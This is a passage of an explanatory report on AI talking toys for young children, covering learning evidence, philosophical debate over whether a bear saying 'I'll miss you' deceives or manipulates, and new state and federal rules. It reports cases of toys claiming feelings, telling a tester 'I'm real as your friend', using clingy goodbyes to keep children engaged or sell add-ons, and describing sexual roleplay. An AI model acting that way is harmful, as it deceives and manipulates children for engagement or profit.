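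The evidence does support a different kind of toy, such as a bear that reads one of 50 checked stories, asks good questions about it and then stops. Few companies make one, perhaps because it would be less impressive in a shop than a bear that can discuss anything. ELLA suggests that a language model could write new stories for such a bear without letting it discuss every subject, though a study of ten children over eight days can't establish that it would be safe.

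### What the toy replaces

Even a good AI tutor could do harm if it replaced something better. In Newser's *AI Toys Are Unsafe for Kids, Advocacy Groups Say*, pediatric surgeon Dana Suskind argues that a child playing with a silent doll has to invent both sides of the conversation, and so practices language and problem-solving. "An AI toy collapses that work," she says, by answering instantly and smoothly. She calls the damage to creativity plausible but unproven. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, she adds that the biggest consideration is what a toy replaces. Ritvik Sharma of Miko replies in the same article that the company's robot encourages children to spend more time with friends and family, but he offers no data.

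Some evidence suggests that talking toys make parents talk less. In a 2016 study, Anna Sosa recorded 26 parents at home with babies aged 10 to 16 months. The parents spoke about 40 words a minute when the babies played with electronic toys that talked or made sounds, 56 with traditional toys and 67 with books. The parents seemed to let the electronic toys talk in their place. These toys could only play recordings, and the babies were younger than most owners of AI toys, but a toy that can converse gives a tired parent even more reason to stay quiet.

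Defenders of AI toys reply that critics compare the toys with an ideal afternoon with a parent. Many parents are at work, cooking or looking after a baby, and some struggle to read aloud in English. American children aged 3 to 6 already watch about an hour and a half of video a day, according to a survey that Xu and colleagues cite. Television also crowds out conversation. In a study of 220 Australian families that Mary Brushe and colleagues published in 2024, three-year-olds heard about seven fewer words from adults for each extra minute of screen time. A toy that replaces half an hour of cartoons may therefore reduce a child's conversation with people very little, and might get her to speak more herself.

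The Elinor experiments fit this defense well because they compare a responsive character with the television program a child would otherwise have watched. The bear story also fits, since a speaker that asked questions did much better than one that only read aloud. But in both cases, researchers chose what the machine would replace. At home, a family might use a talking bear instead of a tablet one day and instead of a bedtime story the next. In Common Sense Media's poll, far more parents expected an AI toy to affect traditional play than were likely to use one in place of screen time.

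In Children and Screens' *AI's Impact on Children's Social and Cognitive Development*, Xu says that AI teaches specific knowledge well, but that there is evidence both that it adds to children's learning and that it undermines what they gain from people. Few researchers are studying the second possibility. A review that Brookings describes found that only about 5 percent of published research on young people and AI examined relationships and attachment. Xu is also running a trial with about 200 children aged 4 to 8 in their own homes, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media*. It again compares interactive episodes with ordinary ones, so it will provide more evidence about learning than about whether AI undermines what children gain from people.

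Some designers try to avoid the trade-off by involving parents. *Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent* (Leech, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent meant to improve how parents and children read together. The robot ELLA sometimes had this effect, though it wasn't built for it. Four-year-old Sarah and her parent were reading a book about a girl who kept trying to ride her bike. When her parent asked what that was called, Sarah answered, "Perseverance...and gumption!" She had learned both words from ELLA.

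## Whether cute design deceives or manipulates children

Suppose a five-year-old is leaving for the park, and her large-eyed talking teddy bear says, "I'll miss you." Toys already talk like this; Miko 3 told one tester that it would be "very sad" if she went away. Almost everyone agrees that the bear won't miss the child, but philosophers disagree about whether such a line deceives or manipulates her, and about who would be to blame.

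### Simulated care as deception

The argument that simulated care is deceptive was first made about robots for older people. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to plans to comfort lonely older people with machines like AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts." *In The Hands Of Machines* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, extended the objection to robot carers. Applied to the bear, their argument runs roughly as follows.

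1. The child gets the comfort of being missed only if she believes, at some level, that the bear will miss her.
2. The bear will not miss her.
3. People want to be loved, not just to feel loved, so comfort that rests on this mistake does not make her life better.
4. It is wrong to encourage such a mistake on purpose, or to sell a product that will foreseeably cause it.
5. So it is wrong to sell a bear that says "I'll miss you."

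Sparrow supports the third premise with a thought experiment about connecting a bedridden grandparent to a machine that produces a convincing illusion of parties and skiing trips. Few people would consider this a good answer to loneliness, even if the grandparent enjoyed it. Sparrow adds that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

The third premise seems to hold for children too. A five-year-old who learned that the bear says the same thing to everyone would probably feel let down, which suggests that she had wanted what it told her to be true. The duty to see the world accurately applies less well to her, since nobody blames a small child for believing in Santa Claus, and any blame would fall on the adults who encouraged the mistake.

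The objection also applies only to the bear's line about its feelings, not to the whole toy, because a child can enjoy the bear's jokes and stories without believing anything about its feelings. Sparrow himself discussed My Real Baby, a robot doll with 15 "emotional states," and concluded that it did not yet raise ethical issues beyond those of other toys and television. He thought a robot given as entertainment was no worse than a spinning top, but that the giver does wrong by hoping or foreseeing that the recipient will treat it like a real companion. A company that calls its bear a child's best friend cannot plausibly claim that it didn't foresee this.

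In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield mainly feared that robots would look after babies and preschoolers for long periods. Drawing on attachment research, they argued that these children might not form secure bonds. They didn't object to robots as toys. They thought the illusion a robot creates became harmful when it lured a child into a false relationship or led parents to overestimate what the robot could do. They reproduced online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, though they could not confirm that the reviews were genuine. In one, a parent wrote that their son called the robot "Kitty Mommy" and hardly talked to the parent anymore.

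In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with much of their article but thought it exaggerated the threat. Their worst fears apply even less to the bear, because half an hour of talk a day is nothing like being raised by a machine. Their point about parents applies better, since a parent who thinks the bear understands the child may leave the child alone with it for longer.

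The Sharkeys later considered children and older people together, in a 2012 book chapter and in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021). In the 2021 article, they argue that deception doesn't require intent. A viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it looks like an inedible species, although nobody planned the resemblance. If they are right, a toy company can't defend the bear by saying it only meant to entertain. The Sharkeys would judge the bear by how the false belief affects the child.

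They were answering Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who count a robot as deceptive only if its designers intentionally make people believe it is a real person or animal. By that standard, the bear isn't deceptive, because the child knows it isn't a live bear. But she can still believe it will be sad all afternoon, and that belief could spoil her trip to the park.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has studied how children and nursing-home residents interact with robots. In an often-quoted line, she holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love." In a 2017 newspaper article about children's toys, she added that a machine friend offers companionship without the demands of friendship, and may get in the way of a child learning empathy. The bear doesn't quite fit this description, because "I'll miss you" sounds like a demand. But since the bear was never sad,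 a child who tries to comfort it can't learn from it whether she succeeded.

### Is it only make-believe?

Defenders of talking toys can reply that children have long said goodbye to their teddy bears, and that many have imagined the bears saying goodbye back.

1. A child who is playing make-believe knows that the story isn't true.
2. Joining in a story that she knows isn't true does not deceive her.
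3. A child who talks with the bear is playing make-believe.
4. So the bear does not deceive her when it says "I'll miss you."

An anecdote in Bryson's *kids with robot dogs* (2019) fits the third premise. When she told two children that a robot dog's anger was only programmed, they looked annoyed. She wondered whether this was because people aren't supposed to break the fourth wall that way. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno uses theories of fiction to make a related case in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016). People cry at films without believing that anyone has died, so someone could feel real affection for a robot pet without the delusion that Sparrow condemns.

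The first two premises seem sound, but the third depends on the toy. The Sharkeys' 2010 article compares three kinds. With an ordinary bear, the child provides the voice herself, perhaps by having the bear whisper in her ear. A puppet speaks without her help, but once left alone with it, she soon sees that it does nothing. A robot keeps talking when no adult is in the room, so she never gets this evidence. The Sharkeys cite an experiment in which preschoolers said similar things about a robot dog and a stuffed dog, but mistreated the stuffed one 184 times and the robot 39 times. Their answers alone would suggest that both dogs were make-believe to them, but their behavior suggests that they took the robot more seriously, though they may just have been wary of a toy that moved.

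Children often step outside a game to ask "for real?", and what happens next is one way to tell whether they are still pretending. An adult with a puppet can answer truthfully and then go back to the story. If a child asks an AI toy bear whether it will really be sad, it could reply, "No, I'm a toy, but I can pretend to be," and she would know the sadness was part of the game. If it says yes, it has given a false answer to a sincere question. The AI toy Bondu did something like this when it told a worried tester, "I'm real as your friend."

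An evasive answer can also mislead a child. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing research on what children find creepy, describes a child who asked a voice assistant whether it would kill them in their sleep. The assistant said it couldn't answer, and the child concluded that it could kill them.

Parents often sustain a child's sincere belief in Santa Claus for years, and most people don't mind, which makes Santa a harder case for critics. But parents do this for the child's enjoyment, and they can decide when to tell her the truth. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) uses the phrase "Santa Claus AI" for the problem of when and how to tell a child that a friendly machine is not a person. If the machine is a toy bear, a parent may not know that it has told the child it will miss her. The company that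 makes the bear knows, or could find out, but has little reason to correct the child's belief.

A company's profit does not by itself turn play into deception. Puppet theaters sell tickets, and what the puppets promise is still pretend. Profit matters when it changes the script. Suppose a company writes a bear character as lonely because that sells more subscriptions. A child who agrees to play with a lonely bear has not agreed to a story written for that reason, and she could not learn the reason from the game itself.

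### Human features that mislead

A robot's human-like features can mislead people even when it says nothing. In 2017, the law professor Margot Kaminski and colleagues described a robot that seems to look away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which classifies forms of what they call dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms it can cause. People automatically assume that something with averted eyes can't see them, and they may not notice when a machine still can. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a commentary on an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, invites readers to imagine household robots made by Facebook. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

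The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks critics have lumped different things together as "deception". He distinguishes three kinds of robot deception, and the bear could deceive in all three ways.

| Kind of deception | What the robot does | Example with the bear |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Misleads someone about the world | Says that the park is closed |
| Superficial state | Signals a feeling or ability that it lacks | Says "I'll miss you" |
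| Hidden state | Conceals an ability that it has | Closes its eyes while a camera behind them records |

Danaher argues that the middle kind, which includes the bear's goodbye, is usually not deception at all.

1. Nobody can look into another mind, so people have to judge one another's feelings by behavior.
2. If a robot's behavior is consistent and complete enough, it is just as good evidence of feeling, whatever the robot is made of.
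3. So a robot that shows affection does not deceive anyone merely because it is a robot.

Even if the argument is right, it gives little support to the bear's claim that it missed a child. Danaher says that painting eyes on a robot should not convince anyone that it can see. An observer would have to check, for example, whether its gaze follows people and whether it can describe their clothes. Missing someone also involves more than saying so. A dog that misses a child may wait by the door, and it greets her differently after a week than after an hour. A typical AI toy's language model does nothing until somebody speaks to the toy again, and the bear might well tell her brother the same thing. Danaher could reply that the bear's affection is incomplete rather than false. But a five-year-old can't make these checks, and the bear's behavior falls far short of showing that it missed her.

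Danaher considers hidden-state deception far more serious and compares it to betrayal. A child who undresses in front of a bear with closed eyes assumes that it can't see her. If it can, she is wronged whether or not her feelings about the bear are mistaken.

He also suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the man who courts her, not knowing that Cyrano writes his letters. Similarly, the child at the door is encouraged to feel that the bear will miss her, while the company behind the bear may want her to come back.

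### When cuteness becomes manipulation

The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, maintain that a robot's emotional signals affect people immediately, without requiring false beliefs. If so, the child might feel a pang at "I'll miss you" even though she knows the bear is a toy. This weakens the charge of deception but strengthens the charge of manipulation, because knowing the truth would not protect her from the feeling.

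Definitions of manipulation vary, but many describe it as influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits a weakness in it. A critic could argue that cute toys in general are manipulative by this definition.

1. An influence is manipulative if it bypasses someone's judgment or exploits a weakness in it.
2. Large eyes and a round head make people want to care for something before they have thought about it, and a five-year-old's judgment is still weak.
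3. So a cute bear manipulates her.

This argument is too broad. It would also condemn picture books and the nurse who speaks softly to a frightened child, because the first premise applies whatever the influence is for and whether or not the response makes sense. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. By this definition, the nurse isn't manipulating the child, because the child really is safe and calm is the right response. The bear's round head isn't manipulative either, since finding a stuffed bear sweet isn't an error. But "I'll miss you" would be manipulative if a designer wrote the line to make the child feel guilty, because the designer knows that the child has nothing to feel guilty about.

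In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Most parents know why a toy has a cute face, but a five-year-old may not understand that a company chose the face to appeal to her. The influence can therefore be hidden from the child even though the face is in plain sight.

Cuteness can serve a commercial aim without being manipulative. A shop profits from the kitten on a pencil case, but the child gets the pencil case she wanted. Manipulation can also occur without a commercial aim, as when a parent programs a talking bear to say that it will cry unless the child eats her peas. A commercial aim matters because it can set the company's interests against the child's. For example, the company might benefit if she stays with the bear instead of going to the park. If the bear's eyes, voice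 and words all push her to stay, its cuteness is part of the manipulation. If the same eyes encourage her to answer a question about a story, they appeal to the same weakness for cuteness, but to her benefit.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They argue that design choices that exploit people's social instincts may be dark patterns, and they see the greatest risk in companion AI, which is meant to build emotional bonds through long contact.

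An AI assistant saying "I'll miss you" to a child is a weak example of manipulation, because the child is already leaving and the assistant asks for nothing. Adding "so stay for one more story" makes it a much stronger example. In experiments, clingy goodbyes kept adults in conversation longer, but nobody has tested them on small children or measured whether a character's large eyes add to the effect.

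A language model could easily produce the line unprompted, so the company may not have written it. But if the company finds from its usage figures that children who hear the line return sooner, and keeps it for that reason, it has chosen the line as deliberately as if it had written it.

### Is the bear more like a dog?

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, thinks people worry about robots partly because they compare them with humans. In her 2021 book *The New Breed*, she proposes animals as a better comparison.

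1. People have long worked with animals and loved them without mistaking them for humans or giving up human friends.
2. Robots, like animals, have abilities that differ from ours and can supplement what people do.
3. So a bond with a robot need not be a delusion or a replacement for human company.

Darling has also suggested that societies might protect some lifelike robots from abuse. Immanuel Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become harder toward other people, and she thinks cruelty to robots could have the same effect. A parent who stops a child from kicking the bear may have this in mind.

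The comparison with a dog answers quite well the fear that a child's affection for the bear will crowd out affection for people. A child who loves a dog usually has friends too, so the one need not replace the other. The comparison is less helpful when the child says goodbye to the bear, because a dog that whines when she leaves may really be distressed. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to the comparison for this reason, and the Sharkeys quote their view that when a robot appears to suffer, "the appearance is a deception." Sparrow would add that a child can be kind to a dog because it needs food and walks, but not to a machine that needs nothing.

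A dog also has no manufacturer that can change how it behaves when a child wants to go outside. Darling recognizes this difference and worries about companies exploiting people's attachment to robots. Her comparison supports letting a child love the bear, but it does not justify a company using that love to keep the child indoors.

### Who is responsible?

Parental authority can justify what a talking bear says only if parents know about it and can change it. A toy company might argue that these decisions belong to parents, who know their children best and already make weightier choices for them, such as their school and religion. But someone who buys the bear has not chosen "I'll miss you" if the box doesn't mention it, or if the company adds it in a later update. The company's argument would be much stronger if a setting let parents choose how the bear says goodbye.

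The child can't give meaningful consent. For older people, the Sparrows proposed that a representative group hear from robot makers and critics, compare robots with realistic alternatives such as more human care, and then decide whether it wanted the robots. Five-year-olds can't do this. An adult who knowingly chooses an AI companion can say that the illusion is harmless because it is voluntary, but nobody can say this on a small child's behalf. Adults must therefore judge what is good for her, and they can't treat her delight as permission. Her dislike should still count, and if the bear frightens her, that is reason enough to put it away. Her inability to consent doesn't show that the bear is wrong for her, since she can't consent to a vaccination either.

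The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that other people should not take away choices a child is entitled to make once she is an adult. Critics could apply this argument to the bear.

1. Adults should not close off important choices that a child will later want to make for herself.
2. A talking toy may shape what she expects from friends, or create a lasting record of her early childhood.
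3. So adults should not give her such a toy.

One sentence at the door does little to limit a child's future, and no long-term study shows that talking toys permanently change what children expect from friends. The argument is much stronger for recordings. The Sharkeys asked in 2010 whether a child whose robot had recorded her life would later have the right to destroy the recordings. If the company keeps what she told the bear at five, she may discover at 20 that someone else decided whether to keep it. This supports deleting the recordings, but it doesn't show that she shouldn't have the toy.

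The maker's responsibility depends mainly on what it could foresee and prevent. The Sharkeys reject blaming the robot, which does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if it was unintended. A toy maker can test a talking bear before selling it by saying goodbye to it a hundred times and reading the replies. If the bear says "I'll miss you", adding one instruction may remove most instances.

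A company can't blame a child for thinking a toy bear has feelings if it gave the bear a voice and made it talk about feelings to encourage that belief. This is true even though children imagine feelings in all sorts of objects.

The supplier of the language model may not know about this bear, but it knows that toy makers use its model. Its duties are therefore more general than the toy maker's, such as asking customers whether their product is for children, testing settings designed for young users and cutting off companies that ignore the rules. Even if the supplier meets these duties, the toy maker still has its own, because only the toy maker decides what kind of character the bear will be.

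The Sharkeys go further and suggest treating sensitive uses of robots, including those for young children, somewhat like medicines. These uses would be prohibited until the maker showed that the product benefited users and caused no psychological harm. This seems too strict for a toy, since nobody could easily prove that even an ordinary teddy bear is psychologically harmless. A narrower rule would require evidence of benefit only when a toy is made to claim feelings. A maker that wanted its bear to say "I'll miss you" would have to show that children gain something from the line that they wouldn't from "Bye! Have fun at the park."

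### Where the arguments draw the line

The arguments treat different goodbyes differently, even when the bear looks and sounds the same.

| What the bear does as the child leaves | Is it deceptive? | Is it manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at her with large eyes and says "Bye!" | No | No |
| Pretends to be sad in a game she started, and stops when she asks | No | No |
| Says "I'll miss you" and insists that it means it | Yes | Possibly |
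| Says "I'll miss you, so stay for one more story" | Yes, if she takes it seriously | Yes |
| Says "I'll miss you, but I could come too if you had the travel pack" | Yes, if she takes it seriously | Yes, to sell something |

A toy bear's large eyes don't deceive a child unless they hide a camera or suggest that the bear can't see. But a bear that says "I'll miss you" when a child leaves for the park is making a false claim about its feelings. Babel and colleagues sort machines into four levels by how much humanity they claim, from a plain vacuum cleaner to a machine that professes emotions or a lasting self. They would allow the highest level only in rare cases, such as a machine telling a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." The bear uses nearly the same words for a trip to the park. Their framework is preliminary, and its boundaries are debatable. For example, they would consider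 letting an educational toy say "I learn so much when you read to me!", which may be just as false.

The same AI toy bear can be designed as a tool or as a friend. If it is meant to help a child practice reading, a parent can check whether her reading improves, and the designers have no reason to make the bear object when the lesson ends. If it is meant to be her friend, success is measured by her attachment, so a sad goodbye looks like a sign that the bear is working. Knox and colleagues define harm from an AI companion partly by comparing it with a more responsibly designed version. By that standard, a defender of the friendly bear has to show both that the child is happier with it than with no toy and that she is no worse off than she would be with an equally charming bear that doesn't make her feel guilty for leaving.

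A lonely bear can be a good character in a story. A child who invents the bear's loneliness can also end it, perhaps by sending the bear to a party while she is out. But if the company uses that loneliness to sell her a travel pack, she can end the story only by buying something or leaving a friend behind. A toy maker could keep the character but make the bear lonely only when the child asks for it, and never when there is something to buy.

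## Laws on chatbot features, children's data and advertising

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that still allow the sale of AI toys and chatbots but limit what they may say to children and remember about them. For example, from 1 January 2027, a company may be breaking state law if its talking bear tells a child in New York "I'll miss you". Older laws on children's privacy and advertising also apply, although lawmakers wrote them with websites and television in mind.

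### New York's twelve "unsafe" features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) into law on 28 October 2026. It applies to any generative AI system that converses "via writing or sound" and adapts to what the user says, including AI toys, companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT. A company may not provide any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" unless it has checked that the user is at least 18, so a user of unknown age must get the same version as a child.

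In the table, the examples that name a toy come from testers, and the rest are invented.

| Feature barred for under-18s | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions | Miko 3 saying it would be "very sad" if the user left |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Kumma calling itself "your best AI friend" |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | "I think painting is more fun than soccer" |
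| Flattery | "You're the smartest kid I've ever met" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely today?" |
| Using health or other personal details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking how last week's swimming lesson went |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Bondu saying "I'm real as your friend" |
| Other designs that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general names them in a regulation | Depends on the regulation |
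| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of adults who could help | "Let's not tell Mom" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Continuing a dangerous game because the child is enjoying it |
| Sexually explicit material | Kumma describing sexual roleplay |

The rules on relationships and memory would change the toys most. A company could still sell a bear that answers questions and tells stories, but the bear could not call itself a friend or bring up the child's dog the next morning. The law has no exception for parental consent.

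The rule on feelings also has no exception for make-believe. It covers a chatbot that presents itself as a "fictional individual or character" with human emotions. A toy bear could tell a story about a sad dragon, but if a child asked it to play the dragon, a strict reading would forbid it. Lawmakers probably weren't thinking of this game, and a prosecutor is unlikely to pursue it, but a cautious toy maker might still program the bear to refuse.

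Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to pay damages, give up profits, and destroy the data it collected unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each forbidden reply counts as one, a toy that says "I'll miss you" once to each of 100 children could cost its maker $2.5 million in penalties.

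Critics mostly object that the terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, asked whether an AI tutor could still say "I think you did a great job on that answer" (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). That sentence offers both an opinion and praise, so it might break two of the rules.

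The Business Council was criticizing an earlier draft, which would have barred chatbots from using the word "I" and let private citizens sue. Lawmakers have since removed both provisions, which were among those the council liked least. The final law still does not define flattery or explain how a court would tell when engagement "supersedes" safety. Other terms are fairly clear without further regulation. For example, the statement "I'm alive" obviously suggests that a toy is alive.

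The attorney general can write rules to settle some of these questions, but companies had only about nine weeks between the signing and the start date. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* points out that New York can also amend a law after the governor signs it.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. He may be right, but his assessment isn't independent. According to a New York State Senate announcement, the bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with Common Sense Media and the attorney general's office.

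### California's time limits and safety plans

California started with a lighter law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a plan for handling talk of suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. New York had adopted a similar law that year, with reminders every three hours and referrals to crisis centers, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025).

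A reminder every three hours suits a teenager who spends the evening in a companion app, but it does little for a four-year-old who talks to a toy bear for 20 minutes at a time. Disclaimers also seem to have limited effects even on older children who notice them.

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that the law applies if a system can serve someone's emotional needs. A plain smart speaker could therefore be exempt, but a toy bear that remembers a child and says it loves her almost certainly isn't. A toy that forgets everything between conversations is a harder case. The law also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, even if they sell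 one for three-year-olds.

Newsom signed a much more demanding successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A company that admits children must also publish a safety policy and set limits that only a parent can change. By default, a child may chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and notifications and long-term memory are off.

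The law also requires a company to take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from, among other things, claiming to have emotions when talking with a child, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rule on flattery is narrower than New York's because it covers only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context." A tutoring chatbot could still praise a child for work she had done well.

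| | New York | California (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Forbidden replies | Barred outright | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Memory | No personal details from earlier sessions | Off by default, but a parent can turn it on |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents |
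| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

The difference between barring a reply and requiring reasonable measures to prevent it matters a great deal for language models because their replies are partly random. No amount of testing can show that a model will never tell a child it's sad. A toy maker that tested thoroughly and fixed the problems it found would have a good defense in California, but in New York it would have to hope for a lenient attorney general. However, companies can dispute what counts as "reasonable", and one with expensive lawyers can do so for years.

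If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may notify a parent only if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the alert wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child about the alert. These conditions partly protect a child who is afraid of someone at home, but the company has to guess from the chat whether the home is dangerous.

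Independent auditors must also check compliance. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release if a chatbot comes out later. But companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, which probably includes every start-up that sells AI toys. Mattel is large enough to face the earlier deadline if it sells a companion toy. So the companies that parents know least about will go longest without an outside check, although they must still assess risks and follow the other rules.

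SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and its replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless the bill's other provisions change this, its amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual timetable. In the six months between, companies would have no duty under either law to send minors the three-hour reminder. They would still need a suicide protocol and have to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.

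OpenAI supported SB 1119. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) endorsed age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental tools, and urged California to preserve teenagers' access to AI. It wrote that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also defended chatbot memory, arguing that remembering earlier conversations can help a chatbot recognize worrying patterns and teach better. The law partly accommodates this, since information a company needs for a child's safety doesn't count as long-term memory.

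A company's support for a law is some evidence that the company can tolerate it, but not that the law will protect anyone. OpenAI already had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many of the required features, so compliance will cost it less than a competitor without one. The letter discusses users aged 13 to 17 and doesn't mention the toy companies that build on OpenAI's models for much younger children. Those companies would have most of the duties under the law because they offer the chatbot.

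By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The laws differ, which worries companies because they may have to make the same toy bear follow different rules in different states.

### What companies may do with a child's voice

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main American law on children's data. It requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), COPPA applies to services directed to children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rules.

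Cute design can count as evidence that a service is directed to children, because the FTC considers factors such as animated characters, subject matter and advertising as well as the age on the label. A company that sells a pastel toy bunny with a microphone and labels it "13+" would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect six-year-olds to use it.

On 22 April 2025, the FTC published the first major update to its children's privacy rules since 2013. Most of the new duties became binding a year later, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025). The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) adds biometric identifiers, including voiceprints and face scans, to the definition of personal information. Companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written retention policy. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explains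 that they also need a parent's separate consent to share a child's data with others for advertising or AI training.

The rules contain a voice-recording exception that the FTC had applied informally since 2017. According to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments*, a company may record a child without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately. A toy that answers a question about dinosaurs and keeps nothing could qualify. A toy that saves the child's name or stores a transcript for 90 days doesn't appear to qualify, so its maker would need consent.

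COPPA's reliance on parental consent also weakens the protection it provides. A parent setting up a toy on Christmas morning, with a child waiting, is likely to agree to whatever terms the app presents. After that, COPPA limits what the company does with the conversation but not what the toy says, so a toy bear could beg a child not to leave without violating the law.

The FTC has applied COPPA to toys and voice recordings for years. In 2018, the electronic toy maker VTech paid $650,000 in the agency's first children's privacy case about connected toys. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC and the Justice Department accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked. Amazon had used recordings to improve its speech recognition, so the case was an early version of the current dispute over training AI on children's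 conversations.

In September 2025, the FTC settled with Apitor, a Chinese company that makes programmable robot toys. Apitor's Android app contained another company's software, which collected children's locations without their parents' consent. The FTC held Apitor responsible even though the other company had collected the data. This matters for makers of AI toys, who often send a child's words to several suppliers. Apitor agreed to follow the rules in future, and the FTC waived a $500,000 fine because the company couldn't pay, according to MLex's *US FTC, robot toy company settle COPPA claims* (2025).

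The FTC also opened a broader "6(b) study" that month into how AI chatbots affect children's and teenagers' mental health (Alston & Bird, 2025). Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding law lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to young users, design their characters and make money from engagement. The answers could provide evidence about the companies' intentions that outside researchers can't get, but none of the seven is a toy maker.

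### When the toy is the advertisement

An American television rule seems well suited to talking toys. Since 1974, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, has opposed "host selling," in which a children's program's own characters advertise to its viewers. Fred Flintstone may advertise cereal during other cartoons, but not during or right next to *The Flintstones*. The FCC reasoned that young children trust the characters they are watching and have trouble telling the program from the advertising. Congress added a limit on advertising time in 1990. If a station shows commercials for a toy during a program about that toy, the whole program counts as advertising.

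A robot that calls itself a child's best friend and then offers her subscriber-only stories is doing what the host-selling rule forbids on television, but the rule binds only broadcasters and cable companies. The reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to the robot because, unlike a television character, it can know the child's name.

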